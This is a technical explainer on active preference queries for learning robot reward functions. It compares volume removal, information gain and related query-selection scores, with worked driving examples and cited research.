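# Active preference queries for learning reward functions: how information gain selects them and how much data it saves

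## Learning a reward function from comparisons

A reward function is a rule that scores each possible behaviour of a robot, with higher scores for behaviour the person concerned would like more. Planning and reinforcement-learning software needs such a rule because it searches for behaviour with a high score. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) argues that writing the rule by hand is extremely hard for complex tasks. Two people may also want different things from the same machine. Preference-based reward learning gets the rule from the person instead. The robot shows two behaviours, the person picks the better one, and a program works out which reward functions fit the answers. In the active version, the program also chooses which two behaviours to show.

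Take a self-driving car that has come up behind slower traffic with one passenger on board. Whatever it does next is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. Suppose two things about a trajectory matter to the passenger: how fast the car goes, and how much room it leaves to the nearest vehicle. These are features, numbers that a program can compute from any trajectory. The reward is then a weighted sum,

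$$R(\xi) = w_{\text{speed}} \cdot \text{speed}(\xi) + w_{\text{room}} \cdot \text{room}(\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory and the two weights are the reward parameters, the only unknowns. The driving simulator that Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use has four features: speed, heading angle, distance from the centre of the lane and smallest distance to another vehicle. Somebody has to pick the features beforehand. A passenger who hates jerky braking has no way to convey it through speed and room.

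Few passengers could score an overtaking manoeuvre as a 6 or a 7 and then keep to the same scale for an hour. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh note in *APReL*, a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, that ratings put a higher cognitive load on people than comparisons do. Demonstrations can also be hard to give. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point to robot arms with many joints and to aggressive driving manoeuvres, which many people cannot demonstrate. When Bıyık and colleagues had participants steer a seven-jointed arm from a keyboard, one commented, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". Even a skilled driver's demonstrations may teach the car the wrong weights, because work by Basu and others from 2017, cited in the same paper, suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

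A preference query avoids both difficulties. It is a set of trajectories, usually two, from which the person picks the better.

### From an answer to a belief

People do not always pick the trajectory with the higher reward. They misjudge or lose attention, and sometimes the two options are nearly as good as each other. A choice model turns this into a probability. Nearly all the work on robots uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which roboticists also call the Boltzmann model:

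$$P(\text{picks } A \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The probability of each answer depends only on the difference in reward between the trajectories. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person acts on that difference. At $\beta = 0$ every answer is a coin flip, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes to choose the trajectory with the higher reward almost every time. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) tuned $\beta$ in the simulations for *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* until about 95% of the answers agreed with the true reward. Doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, so some convention has to fix the scale. Bıyık and colleagues in effect set $\beta$ to 1 for queries by leaving it out, and they limit the weight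 vector's length to at most 1, so a short vector can represent a person who answers erratically.

The program's belief is a probability distribution over the weights. After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in every candidate $w$ by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w) \cdot b_{\text{old}}(w)$$

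We can work through one full update with speed and room each scaled from 0 to 1. The passenger picks trajectory A, which overtakes briskly (speed 0.9, room 0.3), over trajectory B, which hangs back (speed 0.5, room 0.8). To keep the arithmetic short, we assume only three kinds of passenger, equally likely before the choice, and set $\beta = 5$.

| Passenger | Weights (speed, room) | R(A) | R(B) | P(picks A) | Belief before | Belief after |
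|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.553 |
| Even | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.438 | 0.333 | 0.323 |
| Cautious | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.168 | 0.333 | 0.124 |

After one answer, the hurried passenger is the most probable of the three, but none has been ruled out. With $\beta = 20$, the same answer would have changed the three probabilities to 0.785, 0.214 and 0.001. If the assumed $\beta$ overstates how reliably people answer, one careless answer can therefore reduce the probability of the true reward function almost to zero.

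Real weights are continuous, so instead of a table like this one, programs store a few hundred or a few thousand sampled weight vectors. Geometrically, if the passenger never erred, choosing A would mean that $0.4\,w_{\text{speed}} > 0.5\,w_{\text{room}}$, which would rule out all the weights on one side of a plane. Because real answers are noisy, the update instead shifts probability gradually toward weights that favor A, without ruling out the rest.

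The formula is as much a convenient assumption as a finding about people. With a constant $\beta$, it implies that a person becomes more certain of their choice as the difference between the rewards grows. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*. They suggest that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they have too little in common to compare. In their choice model, the noise grows with an option's distance from the person's ideal. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, had already allowed the noise to vary between pairs, with a constant as one of several options.

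Bıyık and colleagues instead add an "About Equal" button as a possible answer. Their model includes a smallest perceivable difference $\delta$, which they set to 1. At that value, the model predicts that a person facing two equally good trajectories will press the button 46% of the time and pick each trajectory 27% of the time.

### At most one bit

The passenger's answer has two possible values, so its entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is at most one bit, which it reaches when both values are equally likely. The expected information from an answer about the weights cannot exceed the answer's entropy. A two-option query therefore provides at most one bit on average, although a surprising answer can occasionally move the belief by more. With $K$ options, the maximum average is $\log_2 K$ bits.

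Most queries fall well short of it. In the worked example, the belief starts with $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of entropy and drops to 1.37 if the passenger picks A, or to 1.44 if the passenger picks B. The expected fall is only 0.18 bits, even though the program gave the two answers nearly equal probability. The rest of the uncertainty about the answer came from the passenger's inconsistency, and resolving it gives no information about the weights. With $\beta = 20$, the expected fall would be 0.66 bits.

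Bıyık and colleagues describe a query that provides almost no information. A car is learning a passenger's preferred merging speed, which is between 20 and 30 mph. To split the range in half, it could ask the passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph. No passenger could tell these speeds apart. They have nearly the same reward whatever the weights, so the answer is almost random.

Because each answer provides at most one bit of information, singling out one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes at least ten answers. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies this argument to rankings of $n$ objects at known points in a $d$-dimensional space, where the person prefers whichever object is nearer to an unknown ideal point. The number of possible rankings grows like $n^{2d}$, so any method needs on the order of $2d \log_2 n$ answers. For 100 objects in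 two dimensions, the paper's exact count gives about 12 million rankings, so a learner needs at least 24 answers, out of 4,950 possible pairs. A learner that chooses comparisons at random must ask about almost all of the pairs to be reasonably sure of the ranking.

For a continuous unknown, Canal and colleagues prove that after $i$ answers the mean squared error is at least

$$\frac{d \cdot 2^{-2i/d}}{2\pi e}$$

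when the unknown point starts out anywhere in a unit cube with equal probability. Their unknown is an ideal point, but the bound needs nothing beyond the one-bit limit and that starting belief, so it holds for reward weights too. Each halving of the typical error costs at least $d$ answers. That is four for the driving simulator's four features and fifteen for a reward with fifteen, however cleverly a program picks its queries. Whether any practical method comes near the floor is a separate matter.

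### Passive collection, pools and synthesis

A claim that active queries save data needs a baseline, and the literature uses "passive" for two quite different ones. The first is a learner who asks the same kind of question but draws the pairs at random. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) contrast active learning with passive collection in the general sense of data that the learner did not select. The second baseline is demonstrations, which Bıyık and colleagues call passive because the robot only records what the person does. They model demonstrations with the same exponential form, in which a trajectory with a higher reward is more likely to be the one demonstrated.

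Comparing active queries with random ones measures the value of selecting queries, because only the choice of query varies. Comparing them with demonstrations can't isolate that value, because demonstrations differ from comparisons in almost every way. A demonstration can carry far more than one bit, and it takes more effort and skill to give. In the keyboard study above, one system learned from five demonstrations and the other from one demonstration plus 15 active queries. The study fairly tests two ways to train a robot, but it can't show how much of any difference came from selecting the queries.

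Active methods also differ in where their candidate queries come from. In query synthesis, a program constructs new trajectories by optimisation, searching the continuous space of possible robot behaviour for the pair with the best score. In pool-based selection, it scores pairs from a stored set and chooses the best. Bıyık and colleagues used a pool for speed in their main comparison of query-selection methods. They generated 500,000 random queries in advance, computed the features once and searched the list each time. Although the pool is random, this approach is still active because it selects queries by their score. Pool-based selection is limited to the pairs already in the pool. Synthesis avoids that limit but needs a way to produce the items it designs, which is easy with a simulated car and harder with, say, a fixed collection of texts. A common remedy is to replace each synthesised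 item with its nearest stored neighbour, but Nadagouda and colleagues warn that the resulting pair may have a geometry unrelated to the intended one.

### Measures of success

A simulated user is a program that answers from a known reward function, so the learned weights can be checked directly against the true ones. The usual measure is the weight-alignment score, which is the cosine of the angle between the true weight vector and a vector sampled from the belief, averaged over the samples. The score is 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true vector. If the passenger in the table is the hurried one, the single answer raises the score from 0.78 to 0.89.

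This check is impossible with human participants because nobody knows their weights. Experimenters can use held-out log-likelihood instead. They set aside some queries that the person has answered and compute the average logarithm of the probability that the learned model assigned to those answers. Pure guessing scores −0.69 in natural logarithms. The result depends on which queries were set aside.

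Regret measures how much true reward the robot loses by planning with the learned weights. It is the highest true reward available minus the true reward of the trajectory that is best under the learned weights.

These measures can disagree even in the toy example. Suppose the true passenger is the even one, who slightly prefers hanging back (0.65 against 0.60), and the car's only options are A and B. An estimate of (0.6, 0.4) has an alignment of 0.98, yet it makes the car overtake, for a regret of 0.05. The cautious weights (0.2, 0.8) have an alignment of only 0.86 but produce the right behaviour. This can happen because a planner's choice stays the same over a range of weights and then changes abruptly.

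Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, find the same thing in a robot planning curved paths. Two estimates, both with an alignment of 0.98, gave regrets of 0.08 and 0.52. When they moved the goal, the estimate that had done worse produced the optimal path, so regret in one environment does not reliably predict regret in another. They also prove that, in the worst case, the loss in reward can be arbitrarily large at any alignment below 1. In numerical tests, they drew random weight vectors, treated each as an estimate of the others, and correlated alignment with the reward that the resulting behaviour earned. The mean correlation was only 0.41 for a navigating robot and 0.45 for both the driving simulator and an arm serving drinks, with wide variation between cases. So although a rising alignment curve is good evidence that a method is finding the weights, it is rather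 weak evidence that the robot will behave better.

Predictive measures have a related weakness. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions under which regret is still high. The main cause is distribution shift, because optimising a learned reward leads to behaviour unlike anything in the test data.

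### Where the method comes from

The idea of choosing data for the information it provides is older than preference learning. Houlsby and colleagues trace the information-theoretic approach to Lindley in 1956. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, showed how to score a candidate measurement by how informative it is expected to be within a Bayesian model, and derived three criteria, each for a different learning goal. MacKay also identified what might be their main weakness, which is that they all assume the hypothesis space is correct. The passenger who hates jerky braking is an example of how that assumption can fail.

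In 2011 Houlsby and colleagues applied the approach to preferences. They treated "is $u$ better than $v$?" as a yes-or-no classification problem and rearranged the information gain so that it uses only entropies of the answer, which are easy to compute, instead of entropies of the parameters. They called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Despite its name, it maximises information gain, unlike later methods that look for pairs on which several learned models differ.

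*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) begins with robot swarms, where an expert can neither write a reward for the individual robot nor demonstrate the group's desired behaviour, but can still tell which of two attempts went better. The algorithm shows the expert one new behaviour at a time, and the expert ranks it against the best so far. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling a cancer treatment. The selection rule favours behaviours likely to turn out well, because the goal was a good policy and an accurate reward was a means to it.

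In robotics, active queries for learning the reward function itself date from 2017, when Sadigh and colleagues synthesised pairs of continuous driving trajectories using volume removal, a score for how much of the belief an answer is expected to eliminate. Within two years, Bıyık and others had found cases where this score fails and proposed information gain instead. More recently, Ellis and colleagues argue that determining every weight wastes questions when many weight vectors lead to the same behaviour. They score a query by how much its answer is expected to bring the remaining candidates into agreement on whatever the designer cares about, such as the ranking of trajectories.

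## How a candidate query is scored and synthesised

For as long as the person keeps answering, an active learner repeatedly draws sample weight vectors from the belief, scores candidate queries against them, shows the person the highest-scoring query and updates the belief with the answer. Ideally it would plan a whole series of questions, since the best tenth question depends on the first nine answers. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that this planning problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it efficiently. Practical programs are therefore greedy, choosing each query as if it were the last.

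### One round of the loop

After $n$ answers, the belief in a weight vector $w$ is proportional to the starting belief multiplied by the probability of every answer so far:

$$b_n(w) \propto b_0(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(q_i \mid Q_i, w)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the $i$-th query and $q_i$ is the person's answer to it. A program can easily compute the right-hand side for any one $w$, but turning it into a true probability would require integrating over every possible weight vector.

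The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm draws samples without computing that integral. It starts at some weight vector, proposes a small random step and compares the product above at the two points. If the product is larger at the new point, the algorithm moves there. If it is smaller, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one, and otherwise stays where it is. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. For the passengers in the earlier table, the probability of picking trajectory A was 0.750 with the hurried weights and 0.168 with the cautious ones. After a passenger picks A, a proposed move from the hurried weights to the cautious ones is accepted 0.168/0.750 = 22% of the time.

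Over a long run, the algorithm visits each region of weight space in proportion to its probability under the belief, and the program keeps some of the visited points as samples. Bıyık and colleagues keep 100. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, keep 1,000 and use an adaptive variant, which adjusts its steps based on the points it has already visited.

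The program then computes the probability of each answer for every candidate query and every sample. With 500,000 candidate pairs and 100 samples, it evaluates the Bradley-Terry formula 50 million times, but each evaluation needs only the difference between the two trajectories' features. An acquisition function condenses the 100 probabilities for a pair into one number. The person sees the pair with the highest number. Their answer adds one more factor to the product, and the sampler runs again on the new belief.

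### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues scored queries by volume removal. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each $w$ by the probability of the answer, which is at most 1, so before rescaling the total belief has shrunk. The shrinkage is the volume that the answer removes:

$$\int b(w)\,\bigl[1 - P(q \mid Q, w)\bigr]\,dw = 1 - \bar p(q), \qquad \bar p(q) = \int b(w)\,P(q \mid Q, w)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(q \mid Q, w_m)$$

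The quantity $\bar p(q)$ is the learner's own prediction that the person will give answer $q$, averaged over the $M$ samples. An answer therefore removes more volume the less the learner expected it. Since the learner must choose the query before it hears the answer, it weights each possible answer by its predicted probability:

$$V(Q) = \sum_{q} \bar p(q)\,\bigl[1 - \bar p(q)\bigr] = 1 - \sum_{q} \bar p(q)^2$$

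With two options, volume removal equals $2\,\bar p(A)\,\bar p(B)$, which peaks at 0.5 when the learner assigns both answers equal probability. In the previous section's worked example, $\bar p(A) = 0.452$, so volume removal was 0.495, almost the maximum, even though the answer provided only 0.18 bits of information.

Bıyık and Sadigh use a more cautious version, as do Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They choose the query for which even the less destructive answer removes as much as possible:

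$$\max_{Q}\ \min\bigl\{\,1 - \bar p(A),\; 1 - \bar p(B)\,\bigr\}$$

For two options, this ranks queries in the same order as the averaged score, because both depend only on how close $\bar p(A)$ is to one half.

Volume removal is a sensible objective when the person answering never errs. Each sampled weight vector then predicts one answer with certainty, and an answer eliminates every sample that predicted the other. When the person's answers are noisy, rescaling the belief restores some of the removed volume. Suppose every candidate $w$ gives the answer a probability of one half. The answer halves the belief everywhere and rescaling doubles it again, so the learner ends with the belief it started with. Volume removal is calculated before rescaling, so it still includes the halving.

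### Information gain

Information gain compares the belief before the answer with the properly rescaled belief afterwards. It is the expected fall in entropy over the weights:

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[H(w \mid q, Q)\bigr]$$

Computed this way, it is awkward. The program would need the updated belief for each possible answer to each of its 500,000 candidates, and then the entropy of every one of those beliefs. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. Writing the entropies as averages of logarithms gives

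$$I(w; q \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w,q}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid q, Q)}{b(w)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{w,q}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(q \mid Q, w)}{\bar p(q)}\right]$$

The two fractions are equal because Bayes' rule says that an answer changes the belief in $w$ by exactly the factor $P(q \mid Q, w)/\bar p(q)$. Splitting the logarithm on the right produces the second form of information gain:

$$I(w; q \mid Q) = \underbrace{H(q \mid Q)}_{\text{robot's uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[H(q \mid Q, w)\bigr]}_{\text{person's uncertainty}}$$

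Only entropies of the answer remain, and the answer has just two possible values. Bıyık and colleagues interpret these entropies as the robot's uncertainty and the person's uncertainty. The robot's uncertainty is the entropy of its current prediction of the answer. The person's uncertainty is the entropy that would remain if the robot knew the weights, averaged over its belief about them. A query scores well when the robot cannot predict the answer but the person would give it confidently. The formula therefore favours easy questions without a separate term for ease.

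With $M$ samples from the belief, the estimate is

$$I(w; q \mid Q) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{q} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(q \mid Q, w_m)\, \log_2 \frac{M \cdot P(q \mid Q, w_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(q \mid Q, w_j)}$$

Estimating information gain requires the same table of probabilities as volume removal, so the computation grows at the same rate. The formula is exact if the person's weight vector is known to be one of the $M$ samples, each equally likely. For the full continuous belief, it gives a slight underestimate on average, because entropy is concave and the average of a finite sample varies. With 100 independent samples and evenly balanced answers, the shortfall is at most about 0.007 bits. It is somewhat larger in practice because successive Metropolis-Hastings samples are correlated.

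*CRED*, *Asking Smarter Questions* and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, all from 2026, still use this estimator to select queries by information gain. *Asking Smarter Questions* changes the choice model, setting the rationality coefficient separately for each query according to which features the person will probably attend to. *Subspace Inference* applies the score to neural-network reward models. The formula stays the same because it needs only samples and answer probabilities, but sampling from a belief over a network's parameters is much harder than sampling four weights.

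### Four queries for two passengers

A small example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose the passenger is either hurried, with weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on room, or cautious, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The car considers the two equally likely, and $\beta$ is 5 as before. It has four candidate queries. The second column gives the first trajectory's features minus those of the second trajectory.

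| Query | Speed, room | Hurried picks first | Cautious picks first | Volume removal | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | +0.98, −0.98 | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| C | +0.28, −0.28 | 70% | 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| D | +0.59, +0.59 | 95% | 95% | 0.095 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

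Volume removal scores A, B and C equally because it depends only on the predicted probability of each answer, which is one half in all three. But an answer to B brings the car's confidence about which passenger it has to 95%, an answer to C brings it to 70%, and an answer to A doesn't change it. A program that ranks these queries by volume removal would therefore choose among them arbitrarily, for example by their order in the list.

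D is useless for a different reason: one trajectory is both faster and roomier, so either passenger would probably choose it. The 5% of surprising answers come from inattention, which is equally likely in both passengers, so a surprising answer doesn't help identify the passenger either. Both scores rank D below B and C, but D still scores 0.095 on volume removal and zero on information gain.

Because information gain has a unit, designers can set it against the trouble of answering. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from the information gain of each query and end the session when the best remaining difference is negative. At a cost of 0.1 bits per question, the car would still ask C if B were unavailable, but it would never ask A or D. The cost can also vary with the query. One version in their experiments is

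$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |\Psi_{\text{largest}}| + |\Psi_{\text{second}}|$$

where $\Psi$ lists the differences in features between the two options, and $\epsilon$ is a constant. It favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, on the theory that people find them easier to interpret. This can pull against the information. Query B changes speed and room by the same amount and gets no discount. A pair that differed by 0.98 in speed alone would get the full discount, but it would be worth only 0.11 bits, because both passengers would probably take the faster option.

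### Identical options

Query A is an instance of a general result, which Bıyık and colleagues state as a theorem: a query whose options are all the same trajectory maximises volume removal. For $K$ options, the predicted probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\sum_{q} \bar p(q)^2 = \frac{1}{K} + \sum_{q} \left(\bar p(q) - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2 \geq \frac{1}{K}$$

Volume removal is 1 minus the left-hand side and can never exceed $1 - 1/K$. If all the options are identical, the choice model gives each a probability of $1/K$ whatever the weights, so every $\bar p(q)$ is also $1/K$ and volume removal reaches its maximum. The same query minimises information gain, which cannot be negative and is zero here because $P(q \mid Q, w)$ equals $\bar p(q)$, making every logarithm in the estimator $\log_2 1 = 0$.

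The proof in *Asking Easy Questions*, repeated in the 2020 article, uses a slightly different expression from the score. It replaces the sum of squared averages with $\mathbb{E}_w \sum_q P(q \mid Q, w)^2$, which squares each probability before averaging over the weights. The conclusion still holds, because identical options also get the highest possible score under this expression. But query B would score 0.095 and query A 0.5, whereas both papers say that two such queries tie, which is correct for the score they use.

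Volume removal has worked even though the query it scores highest is useless. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the optimiser. A search over continuous trajectories usually stops at a local maximum, which may well be more informative than the trivial global one.

There may be a second reason. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley-Terry probability of picking A with

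$$\min\bigl(1,\; e^{R(A) - R(B)}\bigr)$$

and Palan and colleagues print the same approximation beside the choice formula that enters their score. The approximate values for the two answers do not add up to 1. For identical options both equal 1, so neither answer removes any volume. If a program puts this approximation into the max-min score, with rewards scaled so that the exact formula gives the percentages in the table, query B scores 0.47, C scores 0.29, and A and D score 0. That is the same order as information gain. The theorem therefore holds for the exact choice formula, and a program that uses the shortcut when scoring escapes it.

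### Answer entropy and disagreement

Some programs use only part of the information-gain formula. Answer entropy is the robot's uncertainty alone:

$$H(q \mid Q) = -\sum_{q} \bar p(q) \log_2 \bar p(q)$$

This score takes little compute because a single fitted reward model can predict $\bar p(q)$, so the program doesn't need to maintain a belief over the weights. It ignores the person's uncertainty, so it cannot distinguish a question whose answer is hard to predict because the robot doesn't know the weights from one that anybody would answer at random. Queries A, B and C all score 1 bit.

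Answer entropy and volume removal rank two-option queries in the same order, because both increase as $\bar p(A)$ approaches one half. With three or more options, the rankings can differ. For example, predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give higher volume removal than 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 (0.5 against 0.465) but lower entropy (1 bit against 1.18).

Disagreement needs several reward models, which a program can get by training on the same answers from different random starting points. One common form of the score is the variance of their predictions:

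$$D(Q) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl[P_m(A) - \bar p(A)\bigr]^2$$

where $P_m(A)$ is model $m$'s probability that the person picks option A. If two models had the hurried and the cautious weights, query B would score 0.2025, C would score 0.04, and A and D would score 0. Disagreement thus avoids the mistake that answer entropy makes with identical options. If every model predicts a coin flip, the models agree.

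It leaves out how much a given difference in predictions is worth. Suppose two models predict 98% and 90% for one query, and 54% and 46% for another. Disagreement scores these queries equally. Their information gains are 0.022 and 0.005 bits, because an answer carries more evidence when there is less noise to hide it. For small differences the relation is approximately

$$I(w; q \mid Q) \approx \frac{D(Q)}{2 \ln 2 \cdot \bar p(A)\,\bar p(B)}$$

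so disagreement is roughly information gain without the correction for noise. A cruder version counts how many models vote for each option. It would tie B and C, since the hurried model votes for the first trajectory and the cautious model for the second in both.

Another weakness is that a handful of networks trained on the same answers is not a sample from the posterior over reward functions. Their disagreement on a query may be low because the answers so far settle it, or because the networks share an architecture and make the same mistake.

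All these scores measure how much a query helps in learning the weights or the predictions they lead to. Alternatives include maximum regret, which *CRED* (2026) lists, and the behaviour-based score of Ellis and colleagues.

### An "About Equal" answer

Forcing a choice between two nearly equal trajectories produces noise. The "About Equal" button that Bıyık and colleagues add turns the near-tie into an answer of its own. Their choice model adapts one that Krishnan proposed in 1977:

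$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(B) - R(A)}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta + R(A) - R(B)}}$$

$$P(\text{equal}) = \left(e^{2\delta} - 1\right) P(A)\,P(B)$$

A trajectory's reward must exceed the other's by the smallest perceivable difference $\delta$ before the person has an even chance of picking it. The three probabilities add up to 1. When $\delta = 0$, the person never presses the button and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

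An "About Equal" button gives the person a third possible answer. If the person never errs, preferring one option rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Answering "About Equal" rules out weights on both sides and keeps a slab around the plane, where the two rewards nearly match. The third answer raises the maximum average information per query from one bit to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

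It also partly repairs volume removal. At the authors' setting of $\delta = 1$, a person shown two identical trajectories is more likely to press the button than to pick either particular trajectory. The three probabilities are therefore unequal, and this trivial query scores 0.642, just below the maximum of 0.667. At $\delta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, all three probabilities are exactly one third, and the trivial query is again a global maximum. Information gain scores the trivial query 0 at any known $\delta$, because the probabilities don't depend on the weights.

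People presumably differ in $\delta$, and a designer seldom knows it. Bıyık and colleagues offer two remedies. The program can average the information gain about the weights over possible values of $\delta$, which requires a fresh set of weight samples for every value. Or it can apply the usual estimator to the weights and $\delta$ together. This takes much less computation, but the program will then sometimes ask a question mainly to learn about $\delta$ rather than the weights. The same treatment works for an unknown rationality coefficient.

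### Synthesising the trajectories

A score only ranks the candidates that a program gives it. In query synthesis, the program searches for trajectories with a high score. It cannot simply write down a convenient speed and clearance, because the car has to be able to drive the result. The variables are therefore the starting state $x^0$, the inputs $u_R$ of any other vehicles, and the two sequences of control inputs $u_A$ and $u_B$ that produce the options:

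$$\max_{x^0,\,u_R,\,u_A,\,u_B}\ \text{score}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u^t, u_R^t)$$

The function $f$ is the dynamics, which gives the next state from the current state and inputs. For each trial set of inputs, the program simulates both trajectories, computes their features and evaluates the score over the sampled weights. Bıyık and Sadigh improve the inputs with a quasi-Newton method, which uses successive gradients to choose the direction and length of each step. In the driving simulator, a trajectory consists of five steering values and five acceleration values, each held for ten time steps. A query contains two trajectories, so it has 20 numbers to optimise even when the starting state and the other car are fixed.

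The score is a non-concave function of those numbers with many peaks, and the peak the optimiser reaches depends on where it starts. Palan and colleagues warn that in a large and complex control space, both trajectories can be locally optimal and still give the learner little information. Their remedy, iterated correction, includes a third trajectory in every query. It starts as the person's own demonstration, which the person ranks together with two synthesised trajectories. If the person ranks a synthesised trajectory first, it replaces the demonstration in the next query. Every query therefore includes at least one option reasonably close to what the person wants.

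Synthesis is also slow. In Bıyık and Sadigh's simulations, producing one query by continuous optimisation took 79 seconds on average for driving and 189 seconds for a swimming robot, including the time to sample weights. In the keyboard study, participants waited about 45 seconds for each query, and several complained about the wait.

The common fallback is to generate a large pool of pairs in advance from random control inputs. The program scores every pair, so it can't get stuck in a local maximum. Scoring time grows in proportion to the size of the pool, and the best pair is only as good as the random inputs happen to produce. That limit should matter more for an arm that takes 19 successive position commands than for a car with ten inputs, because random inputs are less likely to produce a purposeful reach. However, continuous optimisation also takes the most computation for the arm,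 and Bıyık and colleagues left the arm out when they repeated their simulations without a pool.

A program can save more time by choosing several queries at once. Bıyık and Sadigh select ten from the pool between updates of the belief. The ten highest-scoring queries would all ask nearly the same question, so their best method starts with the top 200 and repeatedly discards the lower-scoring of the two most similar queries until ten are left. The average time per query fell to between four and six seconds, but the last nine queries in each batch are chosen without the answers to those before them. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that some of the saving comes from using a pool rather than from batching, since the method they timed against still used continuous optimisation.

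### Informative but strange

Neither sampling inputs at random nor optimising them ensures sensible driving. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) shows a query chosen by information gain in which one car leaves the road and reverses to where it started. The Bradley-Terry formula favours such extremes. Queries B and C in the table trade speed for room in the same proportion, and B scores six times as high only because its options lie further apart. When widening this gap raises the score, an optimiser will tend to widen it until it reaches the limits of the controls.

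The 2021 paper avoids this by generating the trajectories differently. It samples several weight vectors and, for each, finds the trajectory with the highest reward. Every option is then the best behaviour for a person whose preferences are still possible given the learner's data. This narrows the choice of questions, because the learner can never ask about two mediocre trajectories, even when comparing them would be informative.

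*CRED*, one of two 2026 papers that build on the same idea, synthesises trajectories from sampled weights, scores them by information gain, and also optimises the environment. If every plausible reward function leads to the same route through one environment, *CRED* can search for another where the routes differ, which makes the query more informative.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) presents two ways to choose queries for learning a controller's objective from a person's answers. The controller uses model predictive control, meaning it repeatedly plans a short way ahead by optimising that objective. The first method picks pairs of trajectories from a fixed dataset by combining uncertainty with diversity. The second synthesises new pairs by running the controller as learned so far. This should keep the options plausible, but the method has no exploration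 term yet, so it may keep showing variations on what the controller already does.

### Solving for the most informative pair

Nadagouda and colleagues take a more direct approach. Their method, Info-Synth, works out from the information-gain expression itself where the two options should lie. It describes the person by an ideal point $w$, and the person tends to prefer whichever of two items $p$ and $q$ is nearer to it:

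$$P(\text{picks } p \mid w) = \Phi\left(\frac{\lVert w - q \rVert^2 - \lVert w - p \rVert^2}{\sigma_0 \sqrt{\lVert w - q \rVert^4 + \lVert w - p \rVert^4}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\sigma_0$ sets the level of noise. The denominator grows as the items move away from $w$. Widening the gap between them therefore helps only up to a point, after which the person's answers become less reliable again.

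The method assumes that the belief is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and treats the two parts of information gain in turn. The robot's uncertainty reaches its maximum of one bit when the midpoint of the pair lies at $\mu$, because the situation is then symmetric and both answers are equally likely. What remains is to make the person's uncertainty small. The best direction for the line between the items is the one in which the belief is widest, the principal eigenvector $v_1$ of $\Sigma$. A numerical search over a single number, the distance $r$, completes the pair:

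$$p = \mu + r\,v_1, \qquad q = \mu - r\,v_1$$

The program starts from a rough solution, $r = \sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$, the square root of the total variance. The options therefore move closer together as the belief narrows, and the gap between them halves when the total variance falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

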